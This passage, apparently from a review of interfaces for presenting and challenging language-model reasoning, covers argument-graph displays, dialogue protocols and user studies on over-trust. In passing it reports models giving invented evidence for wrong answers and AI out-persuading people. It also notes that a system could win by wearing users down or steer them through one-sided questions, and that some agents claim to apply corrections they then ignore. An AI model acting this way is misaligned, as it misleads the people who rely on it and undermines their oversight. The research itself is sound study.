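Designers can present reasoning as text or as a diagram. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested a system that draws a language model's reasoning as an argument graph. GPT-5.4 sets out premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, linked by support and objection. Each node contains a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward", "Statue of Liberty", and the full sentence appears when the user hovers over it. Users can open and close branches, and colours and line styles distinguish support from objection.

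The researchers first checked 180 of these graphs, a third of which supported a wrong answer. Of the graphs for wrong answers, half had a false conclusion drawn from valid evidence, 43 per cent had incorrect or invented evidence, and 17 per cent lacked something essential. Graphs for right answers had almost none of these faults, so finding one could help a careful reader recognise a wrong answer.

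In the main experiment, 204 people in the United States each worked on either verbal or visual puzzles, using either graphs or text. The verbal puzzles included working out from a timetable when somebody could have gone to the park and tracking seven objects as they changed hands. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing. The text was organized with headings and bullet points. It came from the same argument map as the graph and contained the same information, so the comparison was a fair test of format.

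Everyone did 15 puzzles, five easy and ten hard. They answered each one, read the model's reasoning, and could then change their answer. In five of the puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. The table shows the difference that graphs made compared with text, in percentage points for the first three rows and in rating points for the last.

| Effect of using a graph | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
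|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong answer (over-trust) | −14 | No significant difference |
| Replacing a wrong answer with the right one | +13 | −23 |
| Rejecting a right answer (under-trust) | No significant difference | +19 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |

On verbal puzzles, all the benefit came from the hard questions, where over-trust fell by 20 points and corrections rose by 18. Each person saw only five wrong answers, so the overall 14-point drop in over-trust means that graph users followed, on average, about 0.7 fewer wrong answers per session. The benefit also seems to have gone mainly to people who said they enjoy thinking hard. The others showed no reliable difference between graphs and text.

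On visual puzzles, graphs did harm on both easy and hard questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the graph and the task. The graph described the shapes in statements, so people had to match each statement to the picture while following the argument. Many people, including more than a quarter of those who commented on the text version, wanted the system to highlight the picture itself.

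The researchers also suspect that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, because participants rated it as more helpful and spent only 28 seconds on each visual puzzle, compared with 37 for text. This would explain the ratings but not the rise in under-trust, since people who found the graphs too convincing should have accepted more of the right answers, and they accepted fewer. Confusion seems at least as likely an explanation.

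In both kinds of puzzle, people gave better ratings to the format that helped them less. Nobody tried both formats, so the ratings show a difference between groups, not a direct choice between formats. On verbal puzzles, graph users found the task more demanding and thought they had learned less. One of them wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic". The graph may have felt hard to follow because it was exposing an error. A hospital that asked doctors which display they liked could end up choosing the one that helps them catch fewer errors.

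### When people also liked the graphs

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, said whether each was correct and, if not, pointed to the faulty step.

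| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students were also most satisfied with the graph, although those who used interactive text were the keenest to study with their format again.

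The graph accounts for at most part of the 12-point gap between graphs and plain text. The three interactive formats had buttons for moving through the steps, a summary of the problem beside the solution, and a consistent colour for each quantity, all of which plain text lacked. Interactive text was seven points better than plain text, and the differences among the three interactive formats were not significant.

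Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90 per cent, more than the graph users did. Finding the faulty step by luck is harder, and the graph's lead over plain text was even larger on that task. But each student saw only one correct solution, so we can't tell from the study whether graphs make people reject sound reasoning, as happened with Graphionale's visual puzzles. The paper also gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time, which looks like a copying error, though it gives separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

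For reasoning that proceeds in words or numbers, then, both studies found that graphs helped people catch errors, and by similar margins. They disagree about whether people liked it, and several differences between them could explain this:

- *Task.* The students' job was to find mistakes, so a visible mistake meant success. Graphionale's users were trying to solve a puzzle, and a mistake in the graph meant that their helper had let them down.
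- *Size.* The mathematics solutions had four to seven steps. Graphionale's hard puzzles needed more branches, and about one in six people who used graphs for verbal puzzles complained about them.
- *Controls.* The mathematics graph appeared one step at a time, and students could click forwards and back. Graphionale's users had to decide for themselves which branches to open.
- *Content of the nodes.* In the mathematics graph, nodes were quantities and links were operations, so students could check a link by doing the sum.
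- *The text it competed with.* Graphionale's text had headings and bullet points and was probably more pleasant to read than the students' plain text.

Neither study varied these features one at a time. Adding step buttons to Graphionale would be an easy way to start, because the effect of stepping through an argument is the hardest to separate from the effects of the other features.

### Letting people change what they see

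A doctor who finds a mistake will want to correct it on the same screen. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system that turns a model's written reasoning into a tree of topics. Users can edit or delete any node and add new ones. When the model has guessed something about the user, such as their budget, Hippo pauses to ask them about it. The model then writes its answer from the edited tree.

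Sixteen people tried Hippo and a version with ordinary editable text on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents whose minds are failing. On seven-point scales, Hippo raised their sense of control from 4.2 with the text version to 5.8, their awareness of the model's assumptions from 4.7 to 6.3, and their confidence in their own decision from 5.1 to 6.1.

The dilemmas have no right answer, so the study couldn't show whether anyone decided better, and Pang and colleagues don't claim that anyone did. More confidence could mean better understanding or too much trust. Seven people said Hippo made them more cautious about the model's answer, and seven said it made them less cautious.

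People rarely edited the tree unless the system prompted them with a question. One person said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". A system designed to invite objections therefore needs more than an edit button, and should point people to the places where its confidence is lowest.

Schröppel (2026) measured judgement in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. His system breaks a solution into steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result, so that people can check one step without remembering the others. Clicking on a step highlights what it depends on. A user who finds a mistake can comment on it, and the model then redoes everything after it.

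Eighty people checked four mathematics solutions each, two right and two wrong, in this format or in ordinary step-by-step text. They rated the new format as easier to use and more useful. But people with the new format judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, against 68 per cent with ordinary text, a difference that was not significant. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 correctly spotted at least one mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Schröppel suggests that length may be the cause, because the self-contained steps made the solutions about three times as long.

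ArgLLM-App, the web version of ArgLLM, lets users challenge arguments directly on the graph. Users move a slider to change an argument's base score or press a button to add an attacker or supporter, and the formula recalculates the claim's strength, so they can see exactly what their change did. In Hippo and in Schröppel's system, an edit instead goes back to a language model, which writes a new answer that may not reflect the edit. ArgLLM-App users can also choose between three formulas in the settings. A bank or hospital should remove this option, since the choice of formula can decide a case. Dejl and colleagues report no user study.

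| System | Effect on people's judgement | Effect on their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Graphionale | Better on verbal puzzles, worse on visual ones | Worse on verbal puzzles, better on visual ones |
| Interactive mathematics formats | Better | Better |
| Schröppel's self-contained steps | No significant difference | Better |
| Hippo | Not measured | Better, including sense of control |
| ArgLLM-App | Not measured | Not measured |

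A feeling of control does not give a buyer evidence of better decisions. The system whose edits have the most dependable effect is the only one with no evidence from users.

### Rules for the display

These studies tested whole interfaces, so they provide weaker evidence for any single feature than for the interface as a whole. The evidence still supports some working rules.

Nodes should be short, with the full text available on demand. Before building Graphionale, Wang and colleagues watched ten people use an early version with whole sentences in the nodes. The participants complained that it was like reading the text again. Users of the finished system rated the shortened nodes 5.45 out of 7 for helpfulness. But shortening can remove the words that matter most. For example, "X, safe for, patient" leaves out the condition "if today's kidney test is right". Labels should keep words such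 as "if" and "unless", even when this makes the labels longer.

The graph should have few layers, but limiting the total number of visible nodes makes more sense than limiting layers alone. One of the ten suggested three or four layers, with three to five nodes in each. Dejl and colleagues let ArgLLM-App generate no more than two layers below the claim, to avoid overloading people. Each argument can still have up to four attackers and four supporters, so two full layers would put 73 arguments on the screen, including the claim.

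People should be able to tell support from attack without reading the nodes. Users rated Graphionale's colour-coding 5.58 out of 7. ArgLLM-App adds plus and minus signs to its green and red links, which helps people who can't distinguish the colours. The strongest argument against the recommendation should be visible from the start, since more than a third of Kornowicz's evaluative group didn't open all the evidence in every round.

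One click on a citation should open the relevant passage of the source. The evidence for this rule is indirect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with the help of a language model that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. But when a physician had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65 per cent of the time, so citations alone don't prevent over-trust. A link to a forty-page guideline is likely to help even less, because a busy doctor won't search it for the relevant sentence.

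When an argument is about an image, the system should mark the part of the image that the argument refers to. Graphionale's visual puzzles are the main evidence for this, and the same reasoning applies to an X-ray.

### A complete graph or a readable one

Some of these rules conflict with the aim of showing people everything that led to the decision. Pang and colleagues drew the whole tree, even when it was large. Wang and colleagues limited the number of nodes and let people open branches as needed, which was the feature their users rated highest.

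Users also disagree about how much of the reasoning they want to see. None of the 16 people in the Hippo study collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and those who explained why said they wanted to see every step. But a neuroscientist who later used Hippo on his own question wanted to skip to the answer halfway through, and a financial analyst collapsed each branch as it appeared.

Readable summaries can hide the step that most needs to be challenged. Suppose the graph for drug X has thirty arguments, and the screen shows the doctor only the top layer, including a node labelled "no contraindications". Two layers below that node is an argument that the patient's kidneys are healthy, based on a test from two years ago. The doctor has newer results, but she can't see from the screen that they matter. If a language model wrote the summary, the summary may also contain errors of its own.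 Correcting it would not change the result, because the calculation uses the underlying arguments.

Hiding the arguments that have the least influence on the result can also hide errors, because an argument may have little influence only because the model has misjudged it. Suppose the recommendation of X starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.9, and the model gives the kidney objection only 0.05. Under the DF-QuAD formula, the recommendation ends at 0.925. Deleting the objection would raise it only to 0.95, so the display leaves the objection out. If the doctor could see the objection and correct its score to 0.95, the recommendation would fall to 0.475, below the cut-off of 0.5.

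Duplicates cause a different problem. In the loan case with two versions of the career-break objection, each scored at 0.9, the claim's final score was 0.305. Deleting both versions would raise it to 0.80 and the applicant would get her loan, but deleting only one would raise it to 0.35, which is still a refusal. A display that showed only arguments whose individual removal would change the outcome would therefore hide both.

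A safer method would be to check how far the result could move if an argument's score were wrong. The software can set each score to 0 and then to 1, recalculate, and continue to show any argument that can change the decision. The kidney objection would stay on the screen, because a score of 1 would lower the recommendation to 0.45. The career-break objection would stay too, provided the software merges the duplicates first. None of the studies above used this method, and when a decision is close it might leave most of the graph on the screen.

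The software should indicate when it hides arguments. A closed branch can show how many objections it contains and whether any argument in it lacks a source or relies on an old one. In the example of drug X, the node would read "no contraindications (1 argument relies on a test from two years ago)", so the doctor would know which branch to open.

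## Conducting the exchange of arguments

Suppose the doctor opens the branch with the two-year-old kidney test and enters the newer result. The system has to respond, and she may want to reply. A *dialogue protocol* specifies what each side may say, which replies count as answers, and how to tell who is ahead. Without one, a system could respond to her objection with fluent text about something else, and she would find it hard to show that it hadn't answered.

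### Moves, replies and the current winner

Modgil describes how such protocols work, drawing on earlier research by Prakken. A participant can make a claim, give an argument, ask why something is so, concede a point or retract one. The protocol lists the legal replies to each kind of move. Every move after the first replies to exactly one earlier move, so the exchange forms a tree.

The system also keeps a public record of each side's commitments. This record contains the content of all claims and arguments, but not of questions. Each side builds its arguments from its own knowledge and this record, so the doctor can use the system's premises in arguments against it.

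To find out who is ahead, the software first marks every unanswered move as winning, then works back towards the first move. A move is winning if all attacks on it are losing, and losing if at least one is winning. A counterargument is an attack, and so is the question "why?", because anyone who makes a claim has to back it up. An argument that answers the question attacks it in turn.

Here is the drug case as a dialogue.

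| Move | Replies to | First claim is now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system claims that the patient should get X | – | Winning |
| 2. The doctor asks why | 1 | Losing |
| 3. The system argues that the symptoms match Y and X treats Y | 2 | Winning |
| 4. The doctor argues that the patient's weak kidneys make X unsafe | 3 | Losing |
| 5. The system argues that today's kidney test was normal | 4 | Winning |

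At the end, nobody has answered move 5, so it wins and move 4 loses. Move 3 then has no winning attack against it, so move 3 wins, move 2 loses and move 1 wins. The result is the same as in Dung's procedure, except that here an unanswered question can defeat a claim. The calculation can also show participants which moves they would have to answer to change the result, which is a kind of feedback Modgil suggested giving students.

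In Modgil's account, conceding or retracting doesn't change the status of the move it replies to. Taken literally, this means that if the doctor withdraws her kidney objection because she had opened the wrong patient's record, the objection still counts. A working system should remove withdrawn arguments from the calculation.

### Persuasion and inquiry

Most formal research on dialogue has dealt with *persuasion dialogues*, in which each side tries to win, rather than *inquiry dialogues*, in which the participants try to find the right answer together. In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) argue that persuasion is the wrong model for people and machines that have to make a decision together. They want the machine to learn people's values as they work together, and people to refine their own views as they explain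 them.

Persuasion and inquiry dialogues need different rules. In persuasion, each side builds its own arguments, whereas in inquiry both can contribute to the same one. For example, the doctor might supply the kidney reading and the system the threshold below which X is dangerous, making an argument that neither could have made alone. The usual rules for persuasion also prevent participants from attacking their own arguments. Inquiry should allow this, and a system that recommends X and then finds the kidney reading should raise it without waiting for the doctor to do so.

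Another reason to avoid persuasion is that machines have become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which AI persuaded 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed the position it argued for. Groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters, persuaded between 24 and 34 per cent. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI's output to a human rate did. A doctor with a sound objection could easily lose an argument to such a system.

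One advantage of persuasion is that opponents look hard for each other's mistakes. Modgil cites the psychologists Mercier and Sperber, who hold that people reasoning alone look for support for what they already believe and overlook the rest. On their theory, discussion corrects this if the participants share an interest in the truth. Partners in an inquiry would lose that benefit if they agreed too quickly, so someone still has to look for objections. The machine can do this without getting tired or offended.

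### Choosing between Dubai and Miami

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that plans a holiday. It knows the user's budget and her tastes in landscape and weather, and it offers her a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. She prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she replies that according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. The assistant then plans the trip to Miami.

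Both of the assistant's proposals follow an *argument scheme*, a template for a common kind of argument. This one is the scheme for action: in certain circumstances, an action will achieve a goal and so promote a value. For Dubai, the parts are:

- *circumstances:* the user's budget and tastes;
- *action:* a week at the Dubai resort;
- *goal:* going on holiday;
- *value:* pleasure.

The argument for Miami differs only in the action. The two arguments attack each other because she can take only one of the trips, so Dung's procedure leaves both undecided.

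Each scheme comes with *critical questions* that test any argument built from it. The scheme for action has sixteen, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would harm some other value. The user's objection to Dubai answers the second of these. No argument attacks her objection, so it is accepted and the argument for Dubai is rejected. The argument for Miami is then accepted too, because only the argument for Dubai attacked it.

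Her objection follows a different scheme, the argument from expert opinion, which has its own critical questions. The assistant could ask whether Amnesty really said this, or whether other experts disagree.

The assistant could have booked Miami as soon as she said she preferred it, but it asked why and learned how broadly her reason applies. If she had wanted a shorter flight, Dubai might still suit her on another occasion. She objected to labour practices instead, and the assistant can consider that objection for other places and other trips if it stores it.

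The example ends a little too early for an inquiry. The assistant should ask the same critical question about its plan for Miami, since a resort there might also treat its staff badly. If so, both arguments would fail, and the person and the assistant would have to compare the problems or look for a third option.

General questions like these can be too vague to help. Modgil describes a dialogue system that helped clinicians argue about which patients should receive donated organs. Its developers found that the standard schemes gave people too little guidance, so they wrote new ones about the safety of medical actions. A doctor will find "Does the patient have a condition that makes this drug unsafe?" more useful than "Does the action harm some other value?"

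In early trials by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, language models could identify which scheme an argument followed, though they confused similar schemes, as human annotators do. They were worse at identifying which critical question an argument answered. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

### When part of an argument is missing

People rarely state their arguments in full, and logicians call an incomplete argument an *enthymeme*. If the user had said only "Dubai has unethical labour practices", she would have made a claim without giving a reason for it. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the assistant to ask why, and the claim doesn't count against Dubai until someone supplies a reason.

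"Why?" is the wrong question to ask when an argument leaves out its conclusion. Xydis gives a fuller list of questions in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues.

| Question | What it asks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The reasons behind a claim | The reasons, or the claim again if there are none |
| And so? | The conclusion that a statement is meant to support | The full argument, or the statement again if nothing more was meant |
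| What did you understand? | How the listener filled in the gaps | The listener's version, which the speaker then confirms or corrects |

His example is a police interview. The suspect says he was in his cousin's building the whole time and that she can confirm it. The officer replies that the cousin has confessed, meaning that she told the police she was asleep and so can't confirm anything. The suspect assumes she said he had left her flat for a few minutes, so he answers that he was on the phone in the corridor, which is part of the building. The officer can't make sense of this answer until asking what the suspect understood.

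A language model that turns typed objections into arguments can make the same mistake. Suppose the doctor types "her kidneys are weak". The model could complete this as "so X is unsafe for her", which attacks the recommendation, but the doctor may have meant "so she needs a lower dose", which only modifies it. The system should show the doctor its version and ask whether it is what she meant, so that she can confirm a correct guess with one click.

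Machines also leave things out. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) presents a game in which a chatbot guesses whether people are introverted from the music they like. If the player asks why, the chatbot gives a fact about the person, such as a liking for high-energy music. If the player doesn't see the connection, the chatbot adds the general rule that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted. The rule is faithful because it comes straight from the simple statistical model that makes the prediction. It is also the part that a player is most likely to dispute, and a list of influential features would not have included it. Berman notes that nobody has yet shown that this kind of exchange improves decisions.

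Ignoring a claim until someone supports it is reasonable when planning a holiday but dangerous when prescribing a drug. If a doctor says a drug is unsafe and is called away before giving a reason, the system shouldn't go on recommending it. Safety objections should hold up the decision until the question is settled. A loan applicant may also have no evidence for a fact about her own life, and the bank could accept it provisionally and ask for a document later.

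### When winning the dialogue means being right

The rules so far would be of little use if a false claim could win just because of how the conversation went. Researchers have therefore proved for several protocols that a claim wins the dialogue exactly when the pooled information justifies it, meaning that Dung's procedure would accept the claim if run on one argument graph containing all the information. This is called a *correspondence result*.

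The result mainly requires the parties to be honest and to make every relevant move that the protocol allows. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider both conditions reasonable for partners who want the right answer. The proofs in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) also require the construction of arguments to come to an end. Xydis argues in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) that a version of the result can also cover incomplete arguments.

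The police interview shows how a participant could win by lying. Xydis based it on *Frazier v. Cupp*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1969. In that case, the officer falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. The protocol would treat this lie like any other premise, and the suspect would lose the argument because of it.

How much the second condition demands depends on whether "pooled" means everything the parties know or only what they have said. In Modgil's version it means what they have said, and the parties must make every argument that follows from that public record. Software can do most of this by searching the record for arguments that nobody has made. But if the doctor knows that the patient is pregnant and doesn't mention it, the dialogue can reach a result that is correct given the record but wrong for the patient.

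### What people say when they argue

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions*, studied how people choose their arguments in a series of experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 142 people read six short conversations and picked what they would say next from four options. They picked an argument that Dung's theory counts as justified 67.3 per cent of the time, and only 8 per cent of participants did so in all six conversations. Because each conversation had several justified options, predicting one of them would have matched the person's exact choice only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing at random and 43 per cent for always predicting the most popular option.

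In one conversation, a couple is discussing whether to buy an SUV. The first spouse wants to, and the second says they can't afford it. Participants took the first spouse's place and could say that:

- the bank offers good car loans;
- interest rates on car loans will be high;
- SUVs are very safe;
- taxes on SUVs are high.

The bank loan was the most popular choice, at 37 per cent. It is the only one of the four choices that the theory rejects, because the point about interest rates attacks it.

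This is a slightly unfair test of the theory, which describes which arguments survive once all of them have been stated, because people were choosing what to say next. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned interest rates yet, so under the rules of a dialogue the loan would be a good reply and would win until someone answered it. People mostly stuck to the subject, with 72 per cent choosing one of the two options that bear directly on whether the couple can afford the car. About half of these people chose the high taxes, which count against the purchase they were supposed to be defending.

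Results from real conversations are harder to explain away. Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed recorded phone calls about capital punishment and jury trials, and online chats about flu vaccination. Even when they considered only the arguments raised in each conversation, at most half of the speakers used a set of arguments that was acceptable under the theory, and 22 per cent used at least two arguments that contradicted each other.

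Rosenfeld and Kraus then tried nine methods of suggesting arguments to one of the two people in a chat about flu vaccination, with 17 chats for each method. A human expert matched what people typed to arguments on a list of 40, and the software offered three suggestions at a time. The table shows how often people took up suggestions from six of the nine methods.

| What the software suggested | Acceptance rate |
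|---|---|
| Two arguments predicted from earlier chats, plus the one closest to the last point | 62% |
| The three arguments closest to the last point | 47% |
| Three arguments predicted from earlier chats | 26% |
| Justified arguments, according to Dung's theory | 11% |
| Random arguments | 10% |
| The arguments furthest from the last point | 3% |

A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the suggestions were good. The software did well partly by suggesting what people were already inclined to say, and in a joint decision the most valuable argument may be one they would rather not hear. But the low figures are a useful warning. If a doctor is discussing side effects and the system brings up the cost of the drug, she will probably ignore it. The system should choose points that could change the decision, interrupt with urgent ones such as a contraindication, and save the others until the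 conversation reaches their subject.

The machine can also make the missing points itself. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added arguments to group discussions. In the second of its two studies, groups whose bot was labelled as an AI moderator raised about 8 per cent more distinct arguments than groups without one. The gain is modest, but people can evidently benefit from the bot even when they are told it is an AI.

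### Discussing university applicants with a machine

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested a full exchange of views in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*. They asked 153 people who had been admitted to graduate programmes in the United States to accept or reject four applicants. One group worked alone. A second group made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and how much each attribute, such as grades or recommendation letters, had contributed to it, and then decided. The third group first said how much each attribute should count for or against the applicant, then saw the AI's figures and could discuss any difference.

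A small statistical model produced the AI's opinions, and the language model GPT-3.5 handled the conversation, using facts that the software drew from the model and its data. The AI could also change its mind. The language model scored the person's argument from 0 to 1 on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic, and a formula moved the AI's opinion towards the person's:

$$
\hat{O}_{AI}=\frac{(1-U)\,O_{AI}+S\,O_{Human}}{(1-U)+S}
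$$

Here $O_{AI}$ and $O_{Human}$ are the two opinions, $S$ is the score of the person's argument, and $U$ is the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to her chances, the person thinks they subtract 5, and $U$ is 0.4. An argument with a score of 0.6 moves the AI's opinion to +4, halfway between the two. Even a very poor argument, with a score of 0.1, lowers it to about +10.4. If the AI is completely certain ($U = 0$), even a perfect argument ($S = 1$) moves its opinion only halfway to the person's.

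This compromise between two opinions makes sense for judgements of degree, such as how much grades should count. It would be a bad rule for the drug case, where a real contraindication should defeat the recommendation and an irrelevant remark should not affect it. Many participants liked the feeling that the AI listened to them, but 13 of the 48 didn't understand why or how its judgement had changed.

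| | Discussion | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.47 | 5.52 |

All of these differences are significant except the one for rejecting correct advice. The accuracy of people who worked alone fell between the accuracies of the two groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

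Discussion therefore reduced over-trust without a clear increase in under-trust. It took more than three minutes per applicant, and each person got about 0.3 more decisions right out of four. Ma and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and warn that their results may not carry over to easier ones. The AI was right on only half of the chosen cases, compared with 80 per cent of its full set of test cases. If people followed and rejected its advice at the same rates on the full set, the advantage of discussion would shrink to about one percentage point, and it would disappear once the AI was right about 86 per cent of the time.

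The conversation may not have produced the benefit. Only the discussion group had to judge every attribute before seeing the AI's view, which alone might have made them harder to sway. They hardly changed their estimates afterwards. On a scale where 0 means keeping one's first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, their median was 0.085, compared with 0.538 for the group that saw only explanations. The typical conversation lasted two rounds. The discussion group was therefore more independent, but there is less sign that its members worked out an answer together with the AI.

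People in the study also left much unsaid. The AI added 11 points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia, and both figures were on the screen. Fifteen of the 48 people in the discussion group identified biases in the AI's opinions without being prompted. This is encouraging, but the correspondence result assumes that everyone would do so.

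### Asking a robot why it is offline

A person sometimes only wants to understand a decision. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol with four moves for this purpose. The user can *query* a decision or a premise, and the machine can *support* it with an argument. Either side can *refute* the other, and either can say *understand* when it has nothing to add. The last move is called "understand" rather than "agree" because the user may understand the machine's reasons and still think they are wrong.

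They proved that every such dialogue ends, because each side has a limited stock of arguments and can't repeat any. They also proved that every finished dialogue succeeds, but only in the weak sense that the machine has given the user enough to derive its decision, if she takes in everything it has said.

The study tested the approach with people using an invented home robot, Roomie, that had lost its internet connection. Of the 97 participants, 49 got a single explanation, and 48 could choose from four follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with the robot.

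| | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, all participants | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, stopped after one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap is very large, but the comparison was uneven. Each test question had four options, so random guessing would have produced one right answer on average, and the single-explanation group did much worse than that. The explanation probably left out what the test covered, while the story pointed people towards wrong answers. The study shows that people learn more when they can ask for what they are missing, but not that arguing helps more than a longer explanation would. Participants also had no way to change Roomie's position.

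The same paper illustrates why people can't realistically be expected to make every relevant move. When two computer programs followed the protocol with very large stocks of knowledge, the longest exchanges averaged 556 moves. Nearly a quarter of the people in the dialogue group stopped after one question.

### Who starts and when to stop

If the machine speaks first, people tend to fix on its answer. Ma and colleagues had people commit to their own judgment first, which seems right for a doctor or a loan officer, who knows the subject and is responsible for the decision. A loan applicant can't say in advance how much each factor should count, so the bank should open with its decision and reasons and let her choose what to question. Even experienced users may want to lead, as five of Ma's participants felt the AI's prompting reduced their control.

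In theory, the exchange ends when nobody has a legal move left, but people stop when they are tired or busy. Under the rule for finding the winner, an unanswered move wins, so a machine that always replies will win whenever the person gives up. The system should therefore record whether the person accepted its last argument or just left. If they left, it should list the unresolved points and show whether any could change the decision.

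The system can also make it easier for people to finish the exchange. It can leave out points that couldn't affect the result and, following Vasileiou and colleagues, never repeat an argument, so that it can't win by wearing people down. Its replies should be short, as eleven of Ma's participants asked. Short replies may save people time and also protect them from undue persuasion, since AI's persuasive advantage disappeared when researchers limited its output.

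### When the disagreement is about values

Some disputes remain after both sides agree on the facts. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use a dialogue about abortion to show what a protocol needs in such cases. The user wants abortion to be illegal because all humans have a right to life. The system asks about a woman's right to choose, and the user answers that the right to life takes precedence. With this ranking, the opposing argument no longer defeats hers, so her claim is restored. The system then asks why the right to life takes precedence, and her claim is again defeated until she gives a reason.

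If every unanswered "why?" defeats a claim, anyone can defeat any claim by continuing to ask, because everyone's reasons run out somewhere. A person who says that life simply matters more to her would lose this way, as would a person who says the same about freedom. The protocol should therefore let people declare a value as basic, and the system should then stop counting the question against them.

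The system can still help by asking about consequences or checking whether the user's views are consistent. In the paper's example, the user turns out to support the death penalty, so she narrows her principle to exclude people who have taken a life.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the machine to explore ethical views without pushing anyone towards one of them, but their own dialogue shows how difficult this is. The system directs every challenge at the user's position, and the only evidence it offers, that giving women the right to choose reduces poverty in developing countries, counts against her view. A system can persuade through its choice of questions even if it never states an opinion. Developers can check for this by testing it with users who hold opposite views and seeing whether it questions them equally hard.

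For a practical decision, the system can show how the result depends on the ranking of values. Suppose drug X works faster than another drug but causes drowsiness, and the patient drives for a living. The system can show that X is better if speed matters more, and that the other drug is better if alertness does. The patient then chooses, and she doesn't have to defend her choice. A loan is different because the applicant can't decide how much risk the bank should take. If she and the bank agree on every fact about her career break but still disagree about the risk, further rounds of argument won't help, and the system should pass the question to someone with authority over the lending rule.

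## Making a correction spread and last

A loan applicant shows that her career break was parental leave. The bank accepts the point and grants the loan. A month later, a man with the same kind of break applies, and the system refuses him because of it. Her challenge changed only the graph for her own application. The software built a new graph for his, and the language model wrote the same argument into it.

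She made a *local challenge*, which changes one case, whereas a *global challenge* changes the rule and therefore later cases too. ArgLLM and ArgRAG allow only local challenges because they build a new graph for every claim.

Models often fail to follow a correction that has been saved as a note for them to read next time. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections that users had given to coding agents and tested whether six models followed them in 19 new tasks. The models followed 31.6 per cent of the relevant corrections when they had no access to them, 42.5 per cent when a memory tool retrieved old ones, and 55 per cent when they were given the full list. Some models repeated a correction in their plan and then didn't follow it. Compliance rose to 70.1 per cent when each correction came with a statement of when it applied and software checked the result against it.

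Repairs also often fail to last. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports experiments in which an ordinary agent that had repaired a mistake once still got the same task right at the second encounter in 52.4 per cent of cases, and at both the second and third in 42.9 per cent.

### ArgEval: correcting the general graph

ArgEval, the treatment system by Dejl and colleagues, makes global challenges possible by building its graphs before any patient arrives. It carries out the first three of these steps once, and the last two for each patient:

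1. *List the options.* A language model reads policy documents, such as clinical guidelines, and builds a hierarchy of possible decisions, with links to the relevant passages.
2. *Build a general graph for each option.* The model uses those passages to write arguments for and against the option, and gives each a base score. It can also follow an argument scheme. The one for brain tumours asks about contraindications, evidence of net benefit, and better alternatives.
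3. *Attach conditions.* The model states when each argument applies, first in words and then in a form that software can check. One argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain that controls something like speech or movement, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a person copes with daily life.
4. *Fill in the patient's details.* The model extracts the details from a description of the case. Software then removes each argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments beneath it.
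5. *Calculate.* The DF-QuAD formula gives each option a strength.

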